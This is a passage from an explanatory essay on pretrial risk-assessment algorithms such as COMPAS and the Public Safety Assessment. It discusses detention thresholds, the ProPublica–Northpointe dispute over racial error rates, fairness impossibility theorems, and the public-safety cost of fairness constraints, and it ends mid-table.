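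Legal standards of proof don't set a risk threshold for detention either. The federal bail statute requires "clear and convincing evidence" of danger, and Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges put that standard at about 75%. But a judge might be 75% sure that a man is dangerous while estimating a one-in-five chance that he will commit an offence before trial. The 75% describes her confidence in the finding, and she still needs to know what chance of an offence is high enough to justify detaining him.

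### Asking officials

A builder could ask the people who will use the tool how bad they consider each kind of error. Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician, has long argued that forecasters should build these judgments into their models. In *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014), he and his colleagues note that ordinary software for logistic regression treats both errors as equally bad, which is usually not what stakeholders want. They worried about the total harm from false positives, so they counted wrongly predicting an absence as twice as bad as failing to predict one. The threshold formula then implies that the court should treat a defendant as likely to miss his date only when the chance exceeds 67%.

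They described this ratio as "broadly consistent with stakeholder preferences" and used it provisionally, as an illustration, so the officials' views seem to have guided the choice without fixing an exact figure. *Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, 2018) assigns statisticians to document the trade-offs and leaves stakeholders to balance them through legal and legislative procedures.

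Officials' answers may reflect which errors they get blamed for. Megan Stevenson observes in a podcast interview, UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, that a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face bad press or even lose her job. But no one finds out if she jails a man who would have committed no crime.

### Asking the public

Stevenson and Mayson asked members of the public instead. They took two principles from the law. Detention must avert more harm than it inflicts, and the detainee's suffering must count in full, because the state may not punish anyone before conviction. To apply these principles, they needed to compare the harm of jail with the harm of crime. Researchers often make such comparisons in dollars by asking what people would pay to avoid each harm, but the answers depend on how much money people have.

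Their online survey had people compare jail and crime directly, without using money. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, say, a month in jail and a burglary. Those who chose the month were next offered a year. After further choices, respondents stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. The survey used the same method for robbery and serious assault. All the questions were about what would happen to the respondent, because people might assume that a stranger in jail had done something to deserve it.

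The median respondent equated a burglary with one day in jail, a robbery with three days and a serious assault with a month. The answers hardly varied by race, gender or class. The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* reports that nearly a third of respondents had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had, and that their median answers were almost identical to everyone else's.

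If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, detaining someone for a month is justified only if it is certain to prevent one. For a two-week detention, the researchers put the threshold at a 50% chance of a serious assault within those two weeks, since two such detentions add up to a month in jail and prevent one assault on average. This assumes that two weeks in jail are half as bad as a month. If most of the harm comes in the first few days, when people lose jobs and places in shelters, the threshold should be higher than 50%.

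In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, the survey's designers accept two other limits: people may not imagine jail or crime accurately, and the method leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods. A parallel survey by Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth did find that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison.

The three crimes don't include murder or rape, which is a more serious gap for a tool meant to prevent violence. If people would accept 20 years in jail to avoid being killed, the same arithmetic would justify detaining someone for a month if they had a one-in-240 chance of committing murder in that time. Much of the public's fear is about such crimes, which are also the hardest to predict because they are so rare.

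### How often is a high-risk label right?

Even the people whom existing tools rate as highest-risk pose a risk far below 50% over two weeks. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study of COMPAS in which 2.5% of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. To prevent one such offence, a county would have to jail 40 of these people for a month each. By the median answer in the survey, jailing them would do 40 times as much harm as it would prevent.

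A county could defend the policy by holding that the typical violent offence is 40 times as bad as a month in jail, or by giving the detainee's suffering less weight than the victim's. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that the second view explains current practice. They find it hard to dismiss the argument that the accused's suffering should count for less because he may be to blame for creating the risk. This argument conflicts with the presumption of innocence, but they concede that when a man has credibly threatened someone, it can seem unjust to give his welfare the same weight as that of the person he threatened. Counting the detainee's suffering at half would lower the threshold for a month's detention from certainty to 50%, and a county would have to count it at one-fortieth to reach 2.5%.

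The high-risk label looks much more accurate over a longer period. Pollanen used COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, which followed people for about two years. Of those the tool classed as high risk for violence, 47% were rearrested for a violent offence, compared with 17.3% of all defendants in the data. A steady rate of 2.5% a month would add up to about 45% over two years, so much of the gap between the two findings may come from the length of the follow-up. A judge deciding whether to jail someone for one month should use the one-month figure, because detention can protect the public only during that month.

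The high-risk label is also correct less often where violence is rarer. In Broward County, COMPAS gave that label to 39.6% of the people who were later arrested for violence and 9.2% of those who were not. Pollanen divides the first figure by the second to get a likelihood ratio of 4.3. In most places, only 2% to 5% of defendants are rearrested for a violent felony before trial. If the rate is 3%, 30 of every 1,000 defendants will be rearrested. The tool would flag about 12 of them and 89 of the other 970, so the label would be right about 12% of the time. This is a projection from the Florida ratio, not an observed rate. For the label to be right half the time at a 3% rearrest rate, the ratio would have to be 32. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6.

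These base rates come from people whom judges released, and they may be safer than the people whom judges detained. But even if the rate were twice as high, at 6%, detention would be justified only if a missed offence were at least about 16 times as bad as a needless detention. Among the ratios in the table, a flag that is right 12% of the time justifies detention only if a missed offence is as bad as ten needless detentions.

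### The Public Safety Assessment's grid

The PSA's makers left this choice to each county or state. Imai and colleagues explain that the PSA scores defendants the same way everywhere. Each defendant gets scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violence. Each jurisdiction then turns these into recommended conditions using a separate decision-making framework that it adapts to local values.

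The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* uses a grid to combine a defendant's scores for missing court and for new crime. Each cell gives a risk level from 1 to 5, and a violence flag raises the level by one. Depending on their new-crime score, defendants who score 2 for missing court fall between levels 1 and 4, and those who score 5 fall between levels 3 and 5. The framework for Davis County, which Utah Courts publish, also makes release conditions stricter for certain offences, including violent ones.

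A local team draws the lines between levels using statutes, research and its sense of what the county can afford. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from APPR, the organisation that supports PSA users, recommends that everyone on the team know the legal foundations and the research. Every line on the grid implies an error-cost ratio, but the team doesn't have to state it.

APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises that the grid should never include detention or money bail, and should use the least restrictive conditions that help people come to court and stay out of trouble. The threshold formula supports a grid of mild conditions. If an unnecessary text reminder is a hundredth as bad as a missed court date, it is worth sending to anyone with more than about a 1% chance of missing court. A county can therefore reasonably recommend reminders at a risk that would never justify jail.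 But keeping detention out of the grid leaves the judge to set the hardest threshold, the level of risk that justifies detention. The judge may depart from the grid's recommendation anyway.

### Liberty as a right

All these calculations treat liberty as something the state may take away for a large enough gain. Stevenson and Mayson cite the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, who objected to preventive detention in 1970, for the opposing view. On this view, the state may never lock up a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime, however large the gain.

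Giving needless detention a very large weight doesn't answer the objection. Long points out that many people would reject the result as a "utilitarianism of rights", an idea he takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. For Nozick, rights limit what anyone may do to a person, so the state may not violate one man's rights even to prevent more violations by others. Whether the weight is ten or a thousand, the state may still jail him if his risk is high enough. Long also thinks it plausible that jailing even someone who would have offended violates his rights. He leaves open how to combine rights with risk, and assumes for the sake of argument that detention is sometimes permissible.

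Stevenson and Mayson reply that liberal democracies already detain people to prevent harm, through quarantine and civil commitment as well as bail, and could hardly govern otherwise. An absolute ban would therefore reach much further than bail. That doesn't make the practice right, and they say they take existing law as given without endorsing it. Their better reply may be that honestly weighing risk against the loss of liberty already rules out most detention. A defender of rights could accept that result and still object to the reasoning, because a more accurate tool or a more fearful public would change the answer.

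In *Taming Dangerousness*, Baughman (2024) argues for a distinct right to pretrial liberty and says it doesn't conflict with public safety, since neglecting the right has led to more crime. The New York City findings are consistent with this for people without a recent record. For people recently arrested for violence, the right does seem to conflict with public safety, and in their cases it would have to hold even if that made the public somewhat less safe.

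The Supreme Court's position is somewhere in between. Governing's *Jail Before Trial Should Be the Exception, Not the Norm* quotes Chief Justice William Rehnquist in *Salerno* as saying that detention before trial is "the carefully limited exception". A state can limit detention by deciding who is eligible before anyone looks at a risk score, as New York did when it ruled out bail and detention for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. A builder can put the same limit into a tool by having it never recommend detention for those charges, whatever the predicted risk. Someone still has to decide how much predicted risk justifies detention for the other charges.

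## Can one tool meet every standard of racial equality?

A county can set one threshold of predicted risk for detention and apply it to defendants of every race. This is one form of equal treatment, but the tool's mistakes may still fall unequally on Black and white defendants. People who want a tool to treat the races equally disagree about whether its mistakes must also fall equally. This disagreement became public in 2016, when journalists and a software company drew opposite conclusions from the same Florida records.

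### The dispute over COMPAS

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then searched public records for new arrests. It describes its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the tool's maker, then called Northpointe, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated every score above 4 as a prediction of rearrest because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. The main comparison covered 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, most of them Black or white.

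| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica's article *Machine Bias* based its charge of bias on the two error rates. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

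Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. A medium or high score was about equally likely to be right for either race, which the company considered the proper test. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. They also accused ProPublica of faulty statistics.

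Both sets of figures could be right because the two sides divided the same people by different totals. In ProPublica's data, 805 Black defendants had a medium or high score and no new arrest. They were 37% of the Black defendants with such scores and 45% of the Black defendants with no new arrest. For white defendants, the number was 349, and the corresponding shares were 41% and 23%. COMPAS was therefore wrong slightly more often when it flagged a white defendant, but among defendants with no new arrest, it flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

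Raising ProPublica's threshold, which some critics thought too low, doesn't remove the disparity. When ProPublica counted only the "high" label, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive it wrongly. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found unequal error rates across the whole range of thresholds.

ProPublica also compared defendants who were similar in age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, and found that the Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. The COMPAS questionnaire also covers work, housing and crime among friends and family, which the comparison left out. The gap may reflect those answers, even though it looks like more direct evidence of bias. Comparing error rates cannot settle whether it is fair to count such answers.

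### Four standards

The two sides were using different definitions of equal treatment, which researchers have since given names.

Calibration requires that, among people with the same risk score, the outcome occur at the same rate in every group. If 60% of the Black defendants who score 7 are rearrested, then 60% of the white defendants who score 7 must be too. Flores and colleagues applied this standard.

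Predictive parity, Northpointe's standard, requires that among people above the threshold for high risk, the same share of each group have the outcome. Researchers call that share the positive predictive value, or PPV. A calibrated tool can still fail this standard if most people above the threshold in one group score just over it, while those in another group score much higher.

Equalised odds, which ProPublica in effect applied, requires the same false positive and false negative rates in every group. Both rates are calculated by grouping people according to what they went on to do, then checking how the tool had classed them.

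Demographic parity requires the tool to class the same share of every group as high risk. COMPAS fails this standard because it classes 59% of Black defendants as high risk and 35% of white defendants. The standard has more support in hiring and university admissions, and Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending. If two groups reoffended at different rates, even a tool that predicted everyone's conduct perfectly would violate it.

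### The arithmetic of the conflict

Northpointe could not have satisfied ProPublica by adjusting its formula, at least not without giving up predictive parity. A short calculation shows why.

Take a group of *N* people with a base rate of *p*, so that *pN* of them will be rearrested. Since the tool misses a share of these equal to the false negative rate (FNR), it correctly classes *p* × (1 − FNR) × *N* people as high risk. For each of these correct labels there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are 40 wrong labels for every 60 correct ones, or two-thirds of a wrong label for each correct one. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives. The false positive rate (FPR) divides that number by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who will not be rearrested, and *N* cancels out:

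FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova used this identity to explain the COMPAS figures. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the last two terms are the same for both groups and the first differs, so the false positive rates must differ. Here are two invented groups for which the tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%.

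| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly classed as high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly classed as high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Group A's higher base rate raises its false positive rate in two ways. More of its members are classed as high risk, so at the same PPV more of them are wrongly labelled. Those wrong labels are also spread over fewer people who would not have reoffended, so each of these people is more likely to get one.

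The bail tool specified earlier had to keep the false positive rates of Black and white defendants within three percentage points of each other. To meet that limit here, the builders could cut group A's rate from 40% to 20%. If the high-risk label must still be right 60% of the time, the tool could then flag only 250 people in group A, of whom 150 are rearrested. It would miss 70% of the group's rearrests instead of 40%. Keeping the false negative rate at 40% would instead require a PPV of 75% in group A, making the label more reliable for that group than for group B. The builders might achieve that with better information about people in group A, but not by moving a threshold. They could also equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging more people in group B, but that wouldn't help anyone in group A.

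The identity also shows that most of the 21-point gap in false positive rates in Broward County comes from the difference in base rates. If white defendants had had the Black base rate, with the same PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rate would have been 38%, not 23%. The rest of the gap arises because COMPAS missed a smaller share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants, which is unsurprising when a larger share of Black defendants score above the threshold.

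### Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem

Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves. They set three conditions. First, the scores must be strictly calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome. Second, the average score of people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups. Third, the average score of people who don't must also be the same in both groups. The last two conditions extend equalised odds from labels to scores.

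According to the theorem, no scoring method can meet all three conditions unless the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The reasoning takes only a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *y* the average score of people who don't, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. The average score of a whole group is then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Calibration makes that average equal to the base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to:

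(1 − *p*) × *y* = *p* × (1 − *x*)

If *x* is 60%, then *y* must be 40% in a group with a base rate of 50%, and about 17% in a group with a base rate of 30%. The same *x* and *y* can satisfy the equation for two different base rates only if *x* is 100% and *y* is 0%, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies equally to a judge who estimates risk in her head, and a county can't avoid it by getting rid of the tool.

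However, the base rates in these results are rates of recorded rearrest, which can differ between groups that offend equally often, as in the example of the two neighbourhoods. When they do, the conflict comes from the record, and a tool that could predict offending itself might avoid it. Courts have long known about this problem. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men by citing arrests for drunk driving. Justice William Brennan doubted the figures, because the police might arrest reckless young men while their female counterparts were "chivalrously escorted home".

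### The case for looking at error rates

The theorems don't settle which standard a tool should meet when it can't meet them all. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were measuring different things. She argues that predictive parity bears on what a judge should believe, while error rates bear on what the judge should do.

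With predictive parity, a judge knows how much confidence to have in a high-risk label when she doesn't know the defendant's race. But her decision should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In Hellman's example, a doctor thinks it very unlikely that a baby has rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because the untreated disease is fatal. A difference in accuracy between groups also isn't enough to show whether anyone has been treated unfairly. An exam might measure men's knowledge less accurately than women's because it gives good grades to men who haven't learned the material. Those errors favor men, so one would want to know the direction of the errors before calling a less accurate exam unfair to them.

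Hellman argues that fairness requires giving false positives and false negatives the same relative weight for each group. If courts convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, everyone would recognise this as racial discrimination. She argues that different ratios of false positives to false negatives can be a form of the same discrimination. She therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the two error rates across groups, which differs slightly from ProPublica's test. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half of it for white defendants. COMPAS thus seems to give less weight to wrongly labelling a defendant high-risk when the defendant is Black than when the defendant is white.

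Hellman accepts that overall error ratios can differ between groups even when a county uses one threshold for everybody. She therefore holds that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but don't constitute it.

Hellman argues that such disparities give a county two reasons to investigate. First, the arrest data may exaggerate the difference between the groups, and correcting the data is worth more effort when the consequences are so unequal. Second, using even accurate data may worsen the effects of an earlier injustice, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. Suppose that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict correctly, but it makes them worse off because they were abused. Her argument depends on the groups' history, so the same disparity between two random groups would give much less reason for concern.

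### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden went further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), arguing that most of the proposed standards are not requirements of fairness. He tests eleven of them with a thought experiment. Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each label as the person's risk score and predicts heads whenever it is above 50%. In this version, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

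| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The algorithm ignores which room a person is in, uses the only relevant fact, and predicts as well as anything could. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Yet it violates equalised odds, predictive parity, demographic parity and Hellman's ratio test, among others. Calibration is the only one of the eleven standards that it can't violate. Half the coins in each room land heads, so unequal base rates can't explain these violations. They arise because the coins in room A are easier to predict. Most of them have a chance of heads far from 50%, while those in room B are all close to 50%.

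If a fair algorithm can fail a standard, then fairness doesn't require meeting it. This is a strong argument against treating unequal error rates as unfair by definition. A county that finds more false positives among Black defendants has to consider whether that group includes more borderline cases before concluding that the algorithm is unfair.

Hedden asks only whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group, which he separates from whether a decision based on it is unjust. He also allows that a violation may be some evidence that a tool relies on race or on proxies for it. He and Hellman are fairly close on error rates, because neither thinks a disparity is enough to make a tool unfair. They differ more over calibration. Hedden thinks fairness probably requires it, because without it the same score would be different evidence for different groups. Hellman sees that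 mainly as a problem about belief.

### Race is not a room

Hedden points out that race differs from his rooms. Nobody has oppressed the people in room A, and being in that room doesn't affect how their coins land. He thinks these differences don't harm his argument, since a single counterexample is enough to show that a standard isn't necessary. His critics think they matter a great deal. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) presents a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, in which they argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Fairness might therefore require a standard for predictions about people even if it doesn't for predictions about coins.

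The moral difference might lie in how belonging to a group affects a person's life. *Relative notions of fairness* observes that many societies have been organised around race and gender, limiting people's access to work, education, credit and housing at the same time. A disadvantage in a risk score adds to these others, whereas someone placed by chance in the less predictable room has no such history.

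The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes how several philosophers have developed this idea. David Grant argues that disadvantaged people often lack the features that would show they are a good risk. A man who lives in a poor neighbourhood and would never reoffend may look the same in the data as neighbours who would. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its builders could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for advantaged groups. Their test has a practical advantage over equalised odds, because it requires builders to improve the tool for the group it serves worst and doesn't reward them for making it worse for everyone else. However, someone still has to decide how much worse predictions for advantaged groups can reasonably become.

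These replies don't refute Hedden's logical point that unequal error rates aren't always unfair. But unequal error rates might still be unfair when past injustice causes them by making members of one group harder to tell apart, and a thought experiment in which people receive coins at random can't rule this out.

### Does the same score mean the same thing?

Calibration is the one standard to survive Hedden's test. Its defenders often say it matters because a calibrated score means the same thing for a Black defendant as for a white one. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that every defendant belongs to many groups, and that calibration by race does not guarantee calibration for the others.

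COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who knows that the scores are calibrated by race might take a Black woman's high score at face value, while a judge who knows the figures by sex would lower their estimate of her risk. She also belongs to an age group, a neighbourhood and countless combinations of these, each perhaps with a different reoffending rate. Philosophers call the question of which group to judge her by the reference class problem, and no statistical fact about a group settles it.

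Hu shows that an imperfect tool can't be calibrated for every possible group, because one could always define a group as the people it was wrong about. The encyclopedia describes a narrower approach, in which calibration matters only for socially significant groups, such as those defined by race and sex. This approach is workable, but it gives up the claim that calibration makes each person's score mean the same thing. There is still a more modest reason to check calibration by race. If a tool weren't calibrated by race, judges would systematically overestimate the risk of one race or underestimate that of another.

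Calibration is also too weak a standard in one respect. A tool that gave all 1,000 members of group B a score of 30% would be perfectly calibrated for that group, even though it ignored everything about them and scored a man with no convictions the same as a man with ten. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not enough for fairness, and suggests that a fair tool may also have to be blind to race and its proxies.

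### Groups and individuals

However his group fares overall, the man with the spotless record might complain that people who are alike should be treated alike, and that he differs from the man with ten convictions. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the principle, but according to the encyclopedia it doesn't settle the COMPAS dispute, because defendants can be alike in two ways. One is that they will behave in the same way. Equalised odds then requires that two men who would both stay out of trouble be equally likely to get a low score. The other is that the evidence about them is the same, in which case calibration requires that two men with the same score be equally likely to reoffend.

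The second reading has the advantage that a judge can act on it, because at the hearing she can see a defendant's record but not his future. The first reading describes what the defendant may care about most, the chance that the court will jail him for something he was never going to do.

The two readings conflict when a county tries to equalise error rates by using a separate threshold for each race. Suppose it detains members of group A above a 50% risk and members of group B above 35%. It would then release a man from group A with a 45% risk and jail a man from group B with the same risk. The groups may have more equal false positive rates, but the second man could reasonably say that the court jailed him because of his race. This example leaves aside whether the law would allow such thresholds.

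Computer scientists have proposed measures of individual fairness, which require a tool to treat similar people similarly. Hellman thinks these measures can express the idea that everyone deserves to be treated rationally, but not that everyone deserves to be treated as an equal. Someone also has to decide which people count as similar. Fabian Beigang has recently proposed matching people from different groups who are alike in every respect except race, then checking both predictive parity and equalised odds on the matched pairs. This may ease the mathematical conflict, but it assumes that race can be separated from everything else in a person's file. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann dispute that sort of assumption. They think being heavily policed or living in a segregated neighbourhood may be part of what it is to be Black in America. If so, matching a Black and a white defendant on their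 arrest records removes some of what the comparison was supposed to measure.

Fairness sometimes requires ignoring real differences between people. Benjamin Eva has proposed that average risk scores should track each group's base rate, because it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The encyclopedia's counterexample is airport security, where everyone's bags are scanned although some passengers pose more risk. Many people would find it less fair if only the riskier passengers had to queue. A court could likewise send every defendant the same hearing reminder.

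### Fair procedure and fair results

A single threshold is a fair procedure in an obvious sense, because the court applies the same rule to each defendant. In Broward County, setting the threshold just above a score of 4 would flag 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. Someone who judges fairness by results will want to know what happens to the people flagged.

Chouldechova analyzes a simple policy that gives people classed as high risk a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the racial gap in the average penalty equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra length of the penalty. If being classed as high risk meant 30 more days in jail, then at Broward County's rates the average Black defendant who did not reoffend would spend about 13 extra days in jail, and the average white defendant who did not reoffend about 7. This gap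 would remain even if the score were perfectly calibrated.

If the county used the same scores to decide who gets help with housing or drug treatment, a false positive would be someone who received help without needing it, and the higher false positive rate among Black defendants would hardly count as a harm to them. This is a reason to judge how a tool is used as well as its formula. A county might reasonably accept unequal false positive rates when a flag leads to a text message but not when it leads to jail.

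Hedden would prefer to leave an accurate prediction alone and correct unjust results elsewhere. He compares this approach to how a government might handle a rush-hour driving charge, which burdens poorer drivers most. The government could keep the charge simple and cut income tax for low earners. In criminal justice, the equivalent might be to release more people under supervision or spend money on neighbourhoods with high base rates. But he concedes that such measures may not be politically feasible, and that the company or court building a tool usually has no power to adopt them. In that case there may be good reason to modify even a fair algorithm or stop using it.

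Others doubt that any procedure is neutral. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter, argues that procedural constraints often presented as neutral tend to reflect a particular set of values. Applying one threshold to everyone's arrest record, for example, takes the records as given. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, similarly argues that most of the statistical definitions encode the interests of the decision-maker and not those of disadvantaged groups. He proposes studying how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. For a bail tool, this would mean counting lost jobs and weeks in jail as well as errors.

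Judging a tool by its results also requires deciding whose results count. Aziz Huq argues for including people whom the tool never scores. Much violent crime takes place within a racial group, so when a court releases a Black defendant who goes on to attack someone, the victim is likely to be Black too. Huq would therefore judge a tool by whether it does Black people as a whole more good than harm. Hellman replies that the morally relevant comparison is only between the Black and white people whom the tool scores. Her position protects a defendant from being made worse off to benefit others of his race, but a tool can pass her test and still leave Black neighbourhoods less safe than another tool would.

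## Does racial equality cost public safety?

A tool that meets one of these standards of racial equality may detain different people from a tool that aims only to prevent crime. Some of the defendants the first tool releases will then commit offences that the second would have prevented. Researchers' estimates of this effect range from almost no extra crime to 9% more violent crime. The estimates differ partly because the researchers studied different decisions and partly because they disagree about how far to trust arrest records.

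### Why a single threshold prevents the most crime

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) treats the choice as a problem of maximising public safety under a fairness constraint. It scores a policy by the violent crimes it prevents, minus a fixed penalty for each person it detains. As in the earlier threshold formula, detaining someone is worthwhile only if his risk of committing a violent crime exceeds a threshold that depends on how bad detention is. His race doesn't enter the calculation, so the best policy uses the same threshold for everyone.

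Suppose a county instead detains white defendants above a 10% risk and Black defendants above 20%. It will release some Black defendants whose risk is 18% and jail some white defendants whose risk is 12%. If 100 people from each of these groups traded places, the jail would hold as many people as before and the county would have six fewer violent crimes. Trades like this are possible whenever the two thresholds differ and there are defendants whose risk falls between them.

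Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that the best way to meet several common standards is to set a different threshold for each race. To meet demographic parity, for example, a county would detain the same share of each group, such as the riskiest 30%. Unless the thresholds happen to be equal, meeting the standard reduces public safety.

The proof treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful. Neither is true, as the paper acknowledges, giving the example of a defendant who is the only person caring for her children. A county could treat her detention as more harmful, and therefore set a higher threshold for it, without considering race. The score also leaves out long-term effects, such as those on a neighbourhood when many of its young men go to jail.

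### The cost in Broward County

To estimate the size of the loss, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's records on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. COMPAS scores have only ten levels and weren't fitted specifically to the county, so the researchers trained their own model, without race as an input, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Given one defendant who was arrested for a violent crime and one who wasn't, their model rated the first as riskier 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS.

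They then looked for the policy that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS scored 5 or more. With a single threshold, the policy detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for violence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers added three constraints, one at a time.

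| Constraint | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detain the same share of each race | 17% | 9% |
| Equalise false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detain the same share of each race among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are relative, so if released defendants would commit 100 violent crimes under the single threshold, they would commit about 109 under demographic parity. The increases also cover two years, and most defendants wait less than that for trial. Over a shorter period, the percentage might be similar, but the number of extra crimes would be smaller.

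The effect of the last constraint depends on which differences between defendants the builders accept as legitimate. The researchers accepted only prior convictions, grouped into four bands. If they had accepted every input to the model, the constraint would have changed no decisions and had no effect on public safety. Someone who thinks that convictions themselves reflect unequal policing will find even the 4% version too permissive.

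Separate thresholds also face a legal obstacle in the United States. A court that released a Black defendant and detained an equally risky white one would be classifying people by race, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect this to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. Hellman thinks the law probably allows builders to use race when deciding which other facts an algorithm should count. Builders could then drop a fact that predicts badly for Black defendants, but this is a more limited use of race than setting a separate threshold for each race.

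### Two groups of 100

An invented example shows where the extra crime comes from. A county has 200 defendants and room to detain 70. In group A, 50 people have a 60% risk of offending and 50 have a 20% risk. In group B, 20 have a 60% risk and 80 have a 20% risk.

| | One threshold | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Detained from group A | 50 | 35 |
| Detained from group B | 20 | 35 |
| Offences prevented | 42 | 36 |
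| People detained who would not have offended | 28 | 34 |

A single threshold detains the 70 riskiest people and prevents 42 offences on average. To detain 35 people from each group with the same number of places, the county has to release 15 people from group A with a 60% risk of offending and detain 15 people from group B with a 20% risk. On average, the releases add nine offences and the new detentions prevent three, so the county prevents six fewer. It also detains six more people who would not have offended, so equality reduces liberty as well as safety in this example.

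The groups don't share these harms evenly. Group A has 15 fewer people in jail, six of whom would not have offended. But if most offences take place within a group, as Huq observes of much violent crime, group A also suffers the nine extra offences. Group B suffers three fewer offences, while 12 more of its members are in jail even though they would not have offended.

Equalising false positive rates reduces public safety slightly less than detaining equal numbers from each group does. Under the single threshold, the false positive rate is 33% for group A and 11% for group B. Both rates become 25% if the county detains an average of 37.5 people from group A and 32.5 from group B, which prevents 37 offences. Detaining equal numbers gives group B the higher rate, at 28% compared with 23% for group A.

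The county could also achieve equal numbers by detaining fewer people. Holding only the 20 riskiest from each group would prevent 24 offences with 40 detentions, and nobody with a 20% risk would go to jail. The next two people, one from each group, have an average risk of 40%, so a county that considers 40% too low to justify detention should stop at 20 from each group. It would have 18 more offences than under the single threshold, but it would also jail 30 fewer people, so not all 18 result from requiring equal numbers.

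### When the records overstate one group's risk

So far the example assumes that the county's risk figures are accurate. But they are based on arrests, a proxy for offending, and the police may have watched group A more closely. Suppose the arrest records are accurate for everyone except the riskier half of group A.

| True risk of group A's riskier half | Offences prevented by one threshold | Offences prevented by equal numbers | Loss |
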